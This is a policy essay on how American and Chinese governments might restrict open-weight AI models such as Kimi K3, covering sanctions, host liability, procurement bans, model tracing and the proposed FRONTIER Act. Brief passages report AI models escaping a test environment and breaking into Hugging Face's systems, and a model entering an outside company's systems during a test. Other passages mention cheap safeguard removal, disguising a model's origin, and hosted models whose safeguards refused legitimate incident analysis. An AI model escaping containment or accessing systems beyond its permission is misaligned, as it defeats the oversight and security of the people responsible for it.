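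The history of encryption only partly supports the argument that controls on open weights would fail. An investigation could not recall PGP once it had been published, but the government also relaxed its encryption rules because businesses and their customers needed strong encryption. Gun files were just as impossible to recall, yet the government kept its controls on them, probably because far fewer people had a lawful need to post them publicly. The value of lawful use therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of copies. By that measure, most open-weight models are closer to encryption, since hospitals, companies and researchers use them for ordinary work, though a model that stood out mainly for its ability to help make weapons would be closer to the gun files.

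## Hosts, business users and government buyers as targets of new rules

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on July 27. Until then, customers could use the model only over the internet. American officials had no obvious way to stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model, and nobody could recall the files after that date. The debate in Washington therefore turned to organizations the government could reach: companies that store or run such models, businesses that build on them, and agencies that buy the resulting products and services.

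### The dispute over Kimi K3

K3 alarmed officials because it was cheap and nearly as good as the best American models. It came first, second and third in three independent rankings (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*), although Moonshot conceded that it still trailed the strongest proprietary models. CEPA's *AI Confusion* put its cost at half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

About a week after the announcement, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that a White House official also alleged that the company had used banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed. Dean Ball of OpenAI and the researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that distillation explained K3's performance. Their doubts matter less for a security rule than for a penalty,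 because a model built without copying could still write insecure code.

Most of the ideas that followed dated from 2025. That year, officials considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, issuing a security advisory, making American hosts liable for breaches, and using Commerce's supply-chain powers, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked all four, but K3 brought them back into consideration. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* adds other proposals from 2026, including a ban on Chinese models in government systems, disclosure requirements, and warning letters from financial regulators.

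| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on a copy already downloaded | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation | Anyone sending items subject to the EAR to the listed company | None | Covers Zhipu; apparently not Moonshot |
| Host liability | American companies that run the model for others | None | No order apparent |
| ICTS prohibition | Suppliers and hosts, or users too if the rule says so | None, unless the rule bans use | Drafts in 2025; no rule on AI models apparent |
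| Security advisory | Nobody | None, unless the holder decides to stop | Three agencies issued one on distillation in September |
| Procurement ban | Agencies and their contractors | Agencies can delete their own copies and require contractors to do the same | Bans in some departments; House chairmen want a broader one |

### Why Zhipu's models are still in use

An Entity List designation restricts what people may send to a company. When BIS listed Singapore-based Megaspeed and six other companies in November 2026, it required a licence to send them any item subject to the EAR, with a presumption that applications will be denied (Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026)). Such a designation does not restrict an American from downloading a Chinese model, because the American is receiving the model. Published weights are also outside the EAR, so even sending them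 back to the company would not need a licence.

The case of Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, shows that adding a developer to the Entity List does little to stop people from using its published models. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025. Twenty months later, the company's GLM-5.3 had more than 400,000 recorded downloads within weeks of release. The American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have both integrated Zhipu models.

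In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then ran Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, without sending anything to Zhipu. According to Uren, this took hours, when such work would usually take days.

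The listing does limit closer cooperation. If an American company improved GLM-5.3 and kept the new weights private, it would probably need a licence to send them to Zhipu, because unpublished American software is generally subject to the EAR. If the company published the weights instead, Zhipu could download them like anyone else. A listing also makes it harder for the developer to buy chips for its next model, though a determined company may try to get them through affiliates or front companies. BIS listed seven related companies in November partly because it saw a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users.

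A source told Axios that listing the Chinese laboratories would "effectively cut off" American access unless a licence was granted. This overstates the law, but it might describe how cautious companies behave, since a compliance department may avoid anything connected with a listed firm. Zhipu's listing is some evidence against a large effect of this kind, but nobody seems to have counted the American companies that avoided its models because of it.

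The administration has also hesitated to use the list. In June 2026, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned new designations again in July. Moonshot was not among the companies BIS added in November.

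Treasury sanctions would work differently, because they can forbid Americans from doing any business with a company. This matters more for K3 than for a model under Apache 2.0 because of K3's licence. Remler, who used to lead AI diplomacy at the State Department, points out in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the licence requires a company selling access to models to have a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Sanctions could block that agreement. A large American host would then have to drop K3 or run it without permission and risk a copyright claim.

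A small host would not need an agreement, nor would a business that ran K3 only for its own work. The Berman Amendment might also protect the free download. Sanctions would therefore mainly affect the few large companies that wanted to sell K3 as a service.

### Making American hosts liable

The White House's 2025 proposal would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. A host could have kept its copy but might have decided that offering the model to customers was no longer worth the risk.

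A liability rule could have nearly the same effect as banning large companies from hosting a model. Suppose a cloud company earns $2 million a year from hosting K3, and a serious breach would cost it $200 million. If hosting has no other benefits, it makes financial sense only if the yearly chance of such a breach is below 1%. Nobody can measure that chance well for a model released last month, so a cautious company would probably stop offering it.

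The rule would also reverse current practice. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves the assessment to customers. The best argument for liability is that it would give hosts a reason to test, but no software company could honestly promise to meet a duty to guarantee security. A rule that protected hosts from liability after a reasonable test would produce more testing and fewer withdrawals.

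Proving the cause of a breach would be difficult. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when prompts touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If the normal rate were 20%, for example, it could rise to 30%. Even then, two-thirds of the flawed programs would have been flawed anyway, so a customer could rarely show that the political trigger caused a particular breach.

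Customers could avoid the rule by renting an empty machine and installing K3 themselves. The cloud company would then supply only computing power and might not know which model was running. It could search its customers' files, but many customers pay for privacy. A customer could also use a host in another country. The Atlantic Council raises a related problem for any ban. An American start-up might improve a Chinese model, and someone in Europe might then host the result.

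The legal basis is uncertain too. A president cannot normally create a new right to sue by executive order, so the White House would need a statute that allowed it to set these conditions. If it relied on emergency economic powers, it would face the same dispute over informational materials that a sanctions order would.

### What an ICTS ban did to Kaspersky

The Commerce Department has used the ICTS rules once against software that was already on many American computers. In June 2024, it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Commerce considered the risk unacceptable however well the product worked, because Russian law could force Kaspersky to help Russia's intelligence services and antivirus software has deep access to the computer it protects.

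The ban required Kaspersky to stop taking new American customers on July 20 and stop sending updates on September 29, but it did not require anyone to delete the software and did not penalize people who kept using it. Antivirus software needs frequent updates to recognize new threats, so an installed copy would soon have become a poor defence. In September, Kaspersky's software on many customers' computers replaced itself with another company's product, UltraAV. A rule that bound only the supplier thus ended most use of the installed software within a few months.

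It could do so because Kaspersky still had a connection to its customers' machines. Moonshot has no such connection to a downloaded copy of K3, which will keep working without updates. K3's information about recent events will become dated and better models will appear, but this will be gradual and would happen even without a ban.

A similar order against Moonshot could stop American hosts from offering K3, block traffic to Moonshot's own hosted version and prevent support contracts. It would therefore affect casual users and large commercial services most. The 2019 order behind the ICTS rules also covers the use of foreign technology, so Commerce could try to ban businesses from running K3 at all. A company that ignored the ban could keep running its copy on a private server, and officials might learn of it only from an employee or an audit.

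Remler compares the Kaspersky order with Commerce's January 2025 rule on connected cars. The car rule covers a category of technology from any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction, so Commerce does not have to decide on each supplier separately. Its software restrictions begin with the 2027 model year, so they do not affect cars already on the road. A rule for AI could likewise cover a category of models in particular uses, such as power-grid control, with limits based on test results.

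A rule covering Chinese models as a category would be harder to escape by founding a new company, but Commerce would have to decide when a model stops being Chinese. If an American firm retrains every weight in K3 on its own data, the result still depends on Moonshot's work. If the firm instead trains a new, smaller model on K3's answers, the new model contains none of K3's weights. The rule would be easy to avoid if it exempted both kinds of model, but covering both would extend it to many American products.

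### Advisories and government purchasing

Agencies can issue an advisory quickly because it creates no legal duty, but each company decides whether to follow it. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Officials had dropped plans for an advisory on Chinese laboratories the year before. A company's lawyers or insurers may take an advisory seriously, especially after something goes wrong. However, a business can learn little about whether its own copy of a model is safe to run from an accusation about how the developer trained it. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill that would address this more directly, by publicizing the risks of Chinese models and promoting American ones.

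The government has much more control over its own purchases. It can order an agency to delete a model from its computers and then inspect them, and it can make deletion a condition of a contract. A procurement ban is the closest of these measures to a recall, but it applies only to people who work for the government or want its money. By July 2026, some departments had banned DeepSeek and other Chinese models, while private companies remained free to use them, according to CNBC reporting quoted by Slashdot.

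Existing lists of banned suppliers work poorly for open-weight models. In June, the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). The listing mainly affects the Pentagon's business with Alibaba. A contractor that downloads Alibaba's Qwen model for free has no contract with the company, so a search of payments and suppliers would not find the model.

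A rule about the technology itself would cover that contractor, if officials knew what it was using. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, has proposed making contractors disclose every AI system they use to perform a contract. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* notes that the draft clause was meant for contracts to supply AI but could be read to cover companies that use AI in their work. The broader reading would reveal far more hidden uses, but it would also make a small supplier responsible for knowing which model its email program or coding assistant contains.

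### What the House committees found

The best public evidence on business use comes from two committees of the House of Representatives, which opened an investigation in April 2026. Their Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a 50-page report on November 20. The House Select Committee on China's announcement of it, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), had a headline about China trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The chairmen plainly favour restrictions, but much of their evidence came from documents and briefings provided by the companies themselves.

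Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies told investigators they had paid Chinese developers nothing (IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)). Sales figures are therefore almost useless for measuring how widely American companies use these models.

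Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot, a Chinese company. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models could have bought Composer 2 without knowing that it was built on one.

The committees chose these companies as illustrations, so the cases can't show how common such use is. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the main open-model repository over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That figure counts downloads, many of them automatic, and does not separate American users from others. In the part of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

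The chairmen compare Chinese models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner argue that models will be harder to trace than equipment, because someone can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products.

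The comparison is convincing on the difficulty of finding the technology but less so on the cost of replacing it. Replacing a model requires no physical work on towers. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses to new models almost immediately. A business that kept its software flexible might need only new tests and some adjustments, whereas one that had fine-tuned a Chinese model on years of its own data would have to repeat the fine-tuning.

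Huawei's customers depended on it for parts and support, whereas Airbnb could keep running its Qwen models even if Alibaba stopped releasing new ones. The committees also accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of user data going to China. But a company that expects a free upgrade every few months could still be hurt if China restricted exports of its best models, as Beijing was reportedly considering in July.

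The committees' 12 recommendations include funding an American open-weight programme, evaluating Chinese models systematically and creating a standard for recording where models come from. The recommendations would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for federal use. They do not appear to include a general ban on private use. As of early December, they remain proposals.

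Some of the committees' security evidence concerns a problem that none of these measures would solve. The committees report that someone could cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. They also cite reports that the attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A US government purchasing rule would not have applied to that attacker, and a rule for American hosts would have mattered only if the attacker had needed an American host.

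### Tracing a renamed model

Enforcing a ban on Chinese models in federal work depends on identifying those models even when they are renamed. The simplest method is to ask suppliers for an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets and other components in a product. In 2026, CISA and its G7 partners published the minimum contents of such a list, which include a model's origin, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) describes identifying components as the starting point for most cybersecurity programmes.

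The list is accurate only if the supplier knows what its model contains and reports it honestly. Anysphere knew what Composer 2 contained and could have listed it, but a company that bought a model from a reseller might not have that information. Because a knowingly false statement in a federal contract can lead to heavy penalties, suppliers would have a reason to find out and tell the truth.

An investigator who has both sets of weights can compare them directly. One common measure treats the weights as two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖). The result is 1 for identical lists and usually close to 0 for models that two companies trained separately. If fine-tuning changed each weight by a random amount about one-tenth of its usual size, the result would be about 0.995. An ordinary fine-tuned copy is therefore easy to recognize, even though fine-tuning changes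 every checksum.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can make the comparison harder. The order of the units inside a layer does not matter, so a programmer can shuffle them and rearrange the connections to match without changing the model's answers. Comparing the models position by position would then show little similarity. The investigator can search for the original order or use measurements that do not depend on it, but heavy retraining and merging make those measurements less reliable too. K3 would be hard to disguise because very few models have 2.8 trillion parameters.

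If the supplier won't share the weights, the investigator can ask both models the same unusual questions and compare their answers. This works on a hosted product, but similar answers can come from shared training data rather than a common origin. If Moonshot did distil Anthropic's Fable 5, as Kratsios alleged, K3 might answer like Fable without sharing any of its weights.

It is not well established how reliably these methods work against deliberate disguise, and even a good test could mislead officials if they applied it to every model. Suppose 1,000 of the 3 million models on Hugging Face are disguised derivatives of banned models. A test that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 950 derivatives and 29,990 other models, so only about 3% of the flagged models would be derivatives of banned ones. If the test wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the other models,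 that share would rise to about 76%.

A federal buyer can trace a model's origins more easily than Hugging Face can. It can ask for a bill of materials, demand access to the weights as a condition of sale, and test a few dozen products instead of 3 million files. If a result looks suspicious, the buyer can require the seller's training records. Tracing is therefore practical enough to support a procurement ban, but much too uncertain to justify automatically removing every file that looks related to K3.

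### The argument over a ban

On July 27, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter that asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and did not mention China. In the copy hosted by Microsoft (2026), they argue that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure, while open weights let many researchers find and fix problems. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports 77 signatories as of the next day, and Lawfare later counted more than 230 companies and organizations.

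Restrictions would cost many signatories money. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them. But OpenAI and Google also signed, although cheap open models compete with their own products. Their signatures are evidence against an accusation by David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. The accusation could still be true, because a source close to the administration told Axios that the laboratories or their allies proposed a ban every few months.

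Anthropic was not on the list the day after the letter appeared, but in his July statement Dario Amodei opposed banning American companies from using open models, because criminals would ignore the ban. He was right that this limits a ban's value as a defence against misuse. But supporters of restrictions also worry that models could harm the legitimate businesses that use them, and a rule binding those businesses could reduce that risk. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese systems can create dependence and security weaknesses even if the Chinese government does nothing to exploit them.

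Critics of a ban say it would deprive Americans of useful tools. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States, which the paper blames for higher prices. Those tariffs are much easier to enforce than a ban on a file would be, because a car has to pass through a port. A ban on models would probably hurt the companies that obeyed it. The clearest example of what they could lose is Hugging Face's investigation, in which the Chinese model helped a victim respond to an attack when American hosted models would not.

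Remler rejects both a ban and inaction. He wants CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to test Chinese models quickly and publish the results. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months. Its joint assessment with Britain of K3 came out within days. Remler estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing. Voluntary standards could follow, then purchasing rules based on them, and finally ICTS restrictions on particular models, developers or uses.

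This sequence of steps would give businesses evidence they can use immediately, even for a copy they already have. For example, a bank that learned K3 was easy to trick with hidden instructions could keep it away from customer emails. This sequence would also give Commerce better reasons to offer a court. The proposal's weakest part is that it would also measure a model's political alignment. A bank might want to know that, but a restriction based on it would raise free-speech objections that a rule about security flaws could avoid.

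The standards would also have to specify whether to test a model as published or with its safeguards removed. Remler expects no Chinese model to pass today, partly because of weak safeguards. If testers removed the safeguards first, as any attacker could, American open models would probably fail too. Testing the published version makes sense for a company choosing a customer-service assistant, because the company has no reason to remove the safeguards, but it is a much weaker guide to what a criminal could do with the same files.

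The White House has kept the dispute over the use of Chinese models separate from its framework for reviewing new models, which explicitly excludes open models that developers have already released. In August, Hoefer, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), described restricting the use of Chinese models as "an access and procurement fight" that was still under negotiation. Four months later, private American companies could still lawfully download and run K3.

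## Why restrictions are written for the next release

Suppose in June, while officials argue about Alder, its developer has trained a successor, Alder 2, but not yet released it. The main American proposals for powerful AI models would affect Alder 2 much more than Alder.

### What a government gains by acting before release

Before release, one known company holds the weights. A single order can stop that company from publishing Alder 2, whereas a recall of Alder would need thousands of strangers to obey. The company can also still change the new model, for example by retraining it without dangerous material.

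This helps only if the government can regulate the company. The US government had eleven days' notice that Moonshot would publish Kimi K3's weights, but no obvious way to stop it. An American developer may also have given early copies to a cloud company or outside testers, though it should be able to list the recipients.

A government can also warn the developer privately and give it time to comply, which it cannot do with everyone who has a copy of Alder. But a warning helps only if the developer can tell whether the rule covers its model, which is difficult when officials keep the threshold secret.

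Nobody depends on Alder 2 yet either, so no business like DoorDash would have to spend months replacing it. But if its release is delayed, the developer loses sales and people go without a tool they would have used. Those people won't complain, because they don't know what they are missing, so officials may underestimate the harm.

A rule for Alder 2 is in some ways legally easier than one for Alder, because it does not punish past conduct and because unpublished weights fall outside the export exclusion for published software. But a licence requirement would be a prior restraint, so if weights count as speech, it might be harder to defend than a ban on hosting Alder. That may be one reason the US government has so far preferred voluntary review to licensing.

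### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directed agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A model that was poor at hacking but unusually helpful with pathogens would not obviously qualify.

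The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The government can get access up to 30 days before those partners do, rather than 30 days before the public release. If partners were due to get a model on October 1, officials could start testing it on September 1, and the public might wait until November. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq.

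By its own terms, the order also cannot be read to authorize a mandatory licence for developing or publishing "new AI models". The exemption for open models came with the framework that officials presented to leading AI companies on August 4, not with the order.

The White House has not published the framework, so public accounts of it come from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. During the review, developers would store the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit their own employees' access. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the framework would mainly affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

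Axios also reported a statement that nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models once they are released. If that account is right, the statement limits only what officials can do under the framework, and it would not protect Alder from an export rule, a sanctions order or a new law.

The reports leave a gap between open and closed models. An American company could sell access to a closed model for months and then publish its weights. The model might need review while it was closed but no longer need it once the weights were published, even though publication can't be reversed.

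Participation may be less voluntary than it sounds. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem. The Fable shutdown had shown them what Commerce could do to a hosted model. The threat of a shutdown is much weaker against a developer that has already published its weights. Officials would therefore have the most influence over an open model's developer before release, but the framework does not cover the developer at that stage.

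### Whether open models should be exempt

The framework's exemption for open models is hard to justify by the usual reasons for acting early. If reviewers miss a danger in a hosted model, the company can still switch it off, but nobody can switch off an open model after release. Review before release is therefore more valuable for open models than for the closed ones the framework covers.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues against exempting open-weight models from the review. He points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got into an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should excuse it from the testing that 1.1 needed. He attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group for smaller technology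 companies. In his view, they had good reason to oppose a ban on open models but went too far in seeking an exemption from review.

Testing an open model with its safeguards already removed would show whether it can give serious help with a weapon. If it can, the developer could offer it only as a hosted service and keep the weights private. This is a better response than MacCarthy's to opponents who say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. That is only partly convincing, because the provider of a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer.

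On August 4, officials told companies that the administration was considering adding open-weight models to its AI framework, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Mitchell's sources said open models could be included in the future, but the report gives no date or capability threshold for including them.

Four months later, no extension appears to have been announced, and outsiders cannot check the current text. The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain it and to learn which companies take part and what legal authority the framework has. A week later, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

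On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It argued that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of these records, which lists a seven-page framework dated July 31. In another 28 records, mostly emails, officials told AI laboratories which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The oldest of these is from June 25, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

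There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer could train its model to do badly on them. The case for keeping the procedure secret is much weaker, because a company planning to publish weights needs to know whether the exemption still applies and can't comply with a rule it hasn't seen.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do to Alder

The proposed FRONTIER Act would replace some of this discretion with published duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

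The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, open or closed. Developers would have to publish a report on each new model's intended uses, any restrictions and the results of its risk assessments before or when they deploy it. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Developers would not need the government's approval to release a model.

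Larger companies would have more duties. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety plan and have a yearly outside audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously.

The bill has no general exemption for earlier releases, but its duties apply to them unevenly. Suppose it took effect on June 1 and Alder was large enough to be covered. The reporting duty applies to a model that is "new or includes a substantial modification", so the developer would probably owe no report for Alder, although the bill does not define "new". If the developer was in one of the larger groups, its safety plan would have to cover all its frontier models, including Alder.

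Publishing a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification" if it calls for a new risk assessment. A company that had sold access to a closed model for a year would then have to report again before releasing the weights. This covers a case that the reported White House framework leaves unclear.

The bill's strongest power, which covers old models as well as new ones, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's deployment of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is defined as a present or impending risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only after a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost the developer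 $10 million a day.

An order of this kind would restrict Alder 2 much more effectively than Alder. It takes effect when officials serve it on the developer, and it also binds the developer's affiliates and anyone who knows about the order and acts with them in the suspended activity. Hugging Face might have to stop hosting the developer's page once it knew of the order. A volunteer in Germany who had never dealt with the developer could argue that the order did not apply to them. The hospital could keep using its copy because the order restricts only what the developer does with the model.

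| Event after the bill becomes law | Is a new report due? | What could an emergency order do? |
|---|---|---|
| Alder stays on its developer's page | Probably not | Make the developer take the page down |
| The developer publishes Alder 2 | Yes | Stop the release if it comes in time |
| A company opens its older closed model | Yes, if opening it calls for a new risk assessment | Stop the release if it comes in time |
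| A student publishes a fine-tuned Alder | Unclear | Cover the altered model, but perhaps not bind the student |

The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer send a letter like the one to Anthropic on that basis, though it might still rely on other export-control grounds. States would remain free to regulate the businesses that deploy and use AI, so they could still act on later uses of Alder.

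### When a new version counts as a new model

A rule for future releases has to distinguish a new model from a copy of an old one. If every small change made a model new, thousands of hobbyists would have to file reports. But a developer could retrain Alder extensively, keep the name and avoid review if no change counted.

The FRONTIER Act does not fully settle whether the student in Jakarta becomes a frontier developer by fine-tuning Alder for a few hours. The bill counts both the original training and any fine-tuning a developer adds toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On one reading, the student qualifies because the total includes Alder's original training, which accounts for almost all of the computation. On another, the student does not qualify because the fine-tuning alone used too little computing power. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how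 a model is deployed, such as a new feature, which doesn't clearly cover new training. It gives officials 180 days to write more detailed criteria.

A draft statute by Dean Ball is clearer about responsibility. Under it, anyone who fine-tunes or substantially modifies an existing model becomes the developer of the result. This suits a company that spends millions retraining Alder for a new purpose, but a student who fine-tunes it probably cannot run serious safety tests. The abandoned Diffusion Rule was more practical because it exempted derivatives of published models unless the additional training was very large. But the amount of additional computing is an imperfect measure of danger, because removing safeguards takes so little.

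Another problem arises when Alder 2 has no dangerous capabilities that Alder lacks. Under the Diffusion Rule, a stronger open model exempted weaker closed ones from control. The FRONTIER Act mostly takes the opposite approach. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only if they can get it "from a source other than a foundation model". The developer therefore could not defend Alder 2's answers by showing that Alder already gives similar ones.

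The Diffusion Rule let one careless release weaken the standard for everyone. The bill could hold back Alder 2 even when anyone planning to misuse it could download Alder instead. A reviewer could reduce this problem by asking how much Alder 2 adds to what people can already do with Alder.

### Proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

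A missed deadline matters far more for open weights than for a hosted service, because finding a serious flaw in Alder 2 a week late could leave hundreds of thousands of copies that no one could recall. The deadline could be later for weights, but a longer wait would also strengthen the constitutional objection.

Anthropic said in June that the government should have legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for regular risk reports and independent evaluators. The company circulated its own draft bill in the autumn.

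Anthropic's proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but only if the company earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic's plan would therefore cover a large company's model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which falls below the bill's threshold, but not a small laboratory's model trained with 2 × 10²⁶, which the bill would cover.

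Exempting small companies from restrictions makes more sense for hosted models than for open ones, because a developer's size is a poor guide to how far an open model will spread. A small company's hosted service may have few users, but if the company releases the model's weights, anyone can copy them, and a large cloud company can run the model for millions of people.

### China's choice about future releases

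Unlike the US government in July, the Chinese government has power over the companies that publish the strongest Chinese models. It has not yet used that power to stop the main open releases.

On July 17, the day after Moonshot announced K3, President Xi Jinping called for countries to "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a promise to keep publishing weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi went on to call for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. The quoted phrase also comes from a 2017 government plan, written before modern language models existed. Webster concludes that officials want both openness and control and have not decided how to balance them.

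Beijing has good reasons to allow more releases. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investors and possibly cloud customers. They also put pressure on American competitors' prices while chip controls make it hard for Chinese companies to serve many users themselves.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end this policy, because the strongest models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware and the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would have to use to reach people. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. A future model that could break into Chinese banks would be just as available to foreign criminals as to Chinese programmers.

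In July, Beijing was also reportedly considering limits on overseas access to China's best models. If it adopted them, the effect would depend on how foreigners use a model. Moonshot could stop serving foreign customers through its hosted service on the first day. Alibaba could keep its next Qwen model private or offer it only in China. But copies already abroad, such as Airbnb's customized Qwen models, would keep running, and people could keep sharing the versions released under Apache 2.0.

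China would therefore face the same problem with earlier releases as the United States. A Chinese limit might make American companies less dependent on future Chinese models, which some in Washington want. If foreigners expected a limit, they might save copies of the newest weights before it took effect.

### Foreign developers, leaks and closed companies

An American rule for future releases is easiest to apply to American developers. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said the White House framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Kyle Chan of Brookings noted in the same article that many of the best open models are Chinese. A strict rule could therefore delay American open models while leaving their main competitors free to publish.

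The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer includes any entity in "interstate or foreign commerce", which might cover Moonshot, but collecting a fine from a company with few American assets would be harder. MacCarthy would require foreign and domestic models to pass a safety review before entering the American market. This could influence a company such as Moonshot, which wants American revenue and could lose the chance to license K3 to large American hosts, but it would have little effect on a developer that gives everything away.

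MacCarthy also argues that a ban would make failed models hard for criminals to get, because they would need a site like Hugging Face or a large cloud company. He underestimates torrents and private machines, although his argument is more plausible for a model of K3's size. His better suggestion is to cooperate with China on a few shared dangers, such as biological weapons. If each government reviewed its own developers' models before release, it could stop releases that the other could not. Talks on AI safety were due to begin in September.

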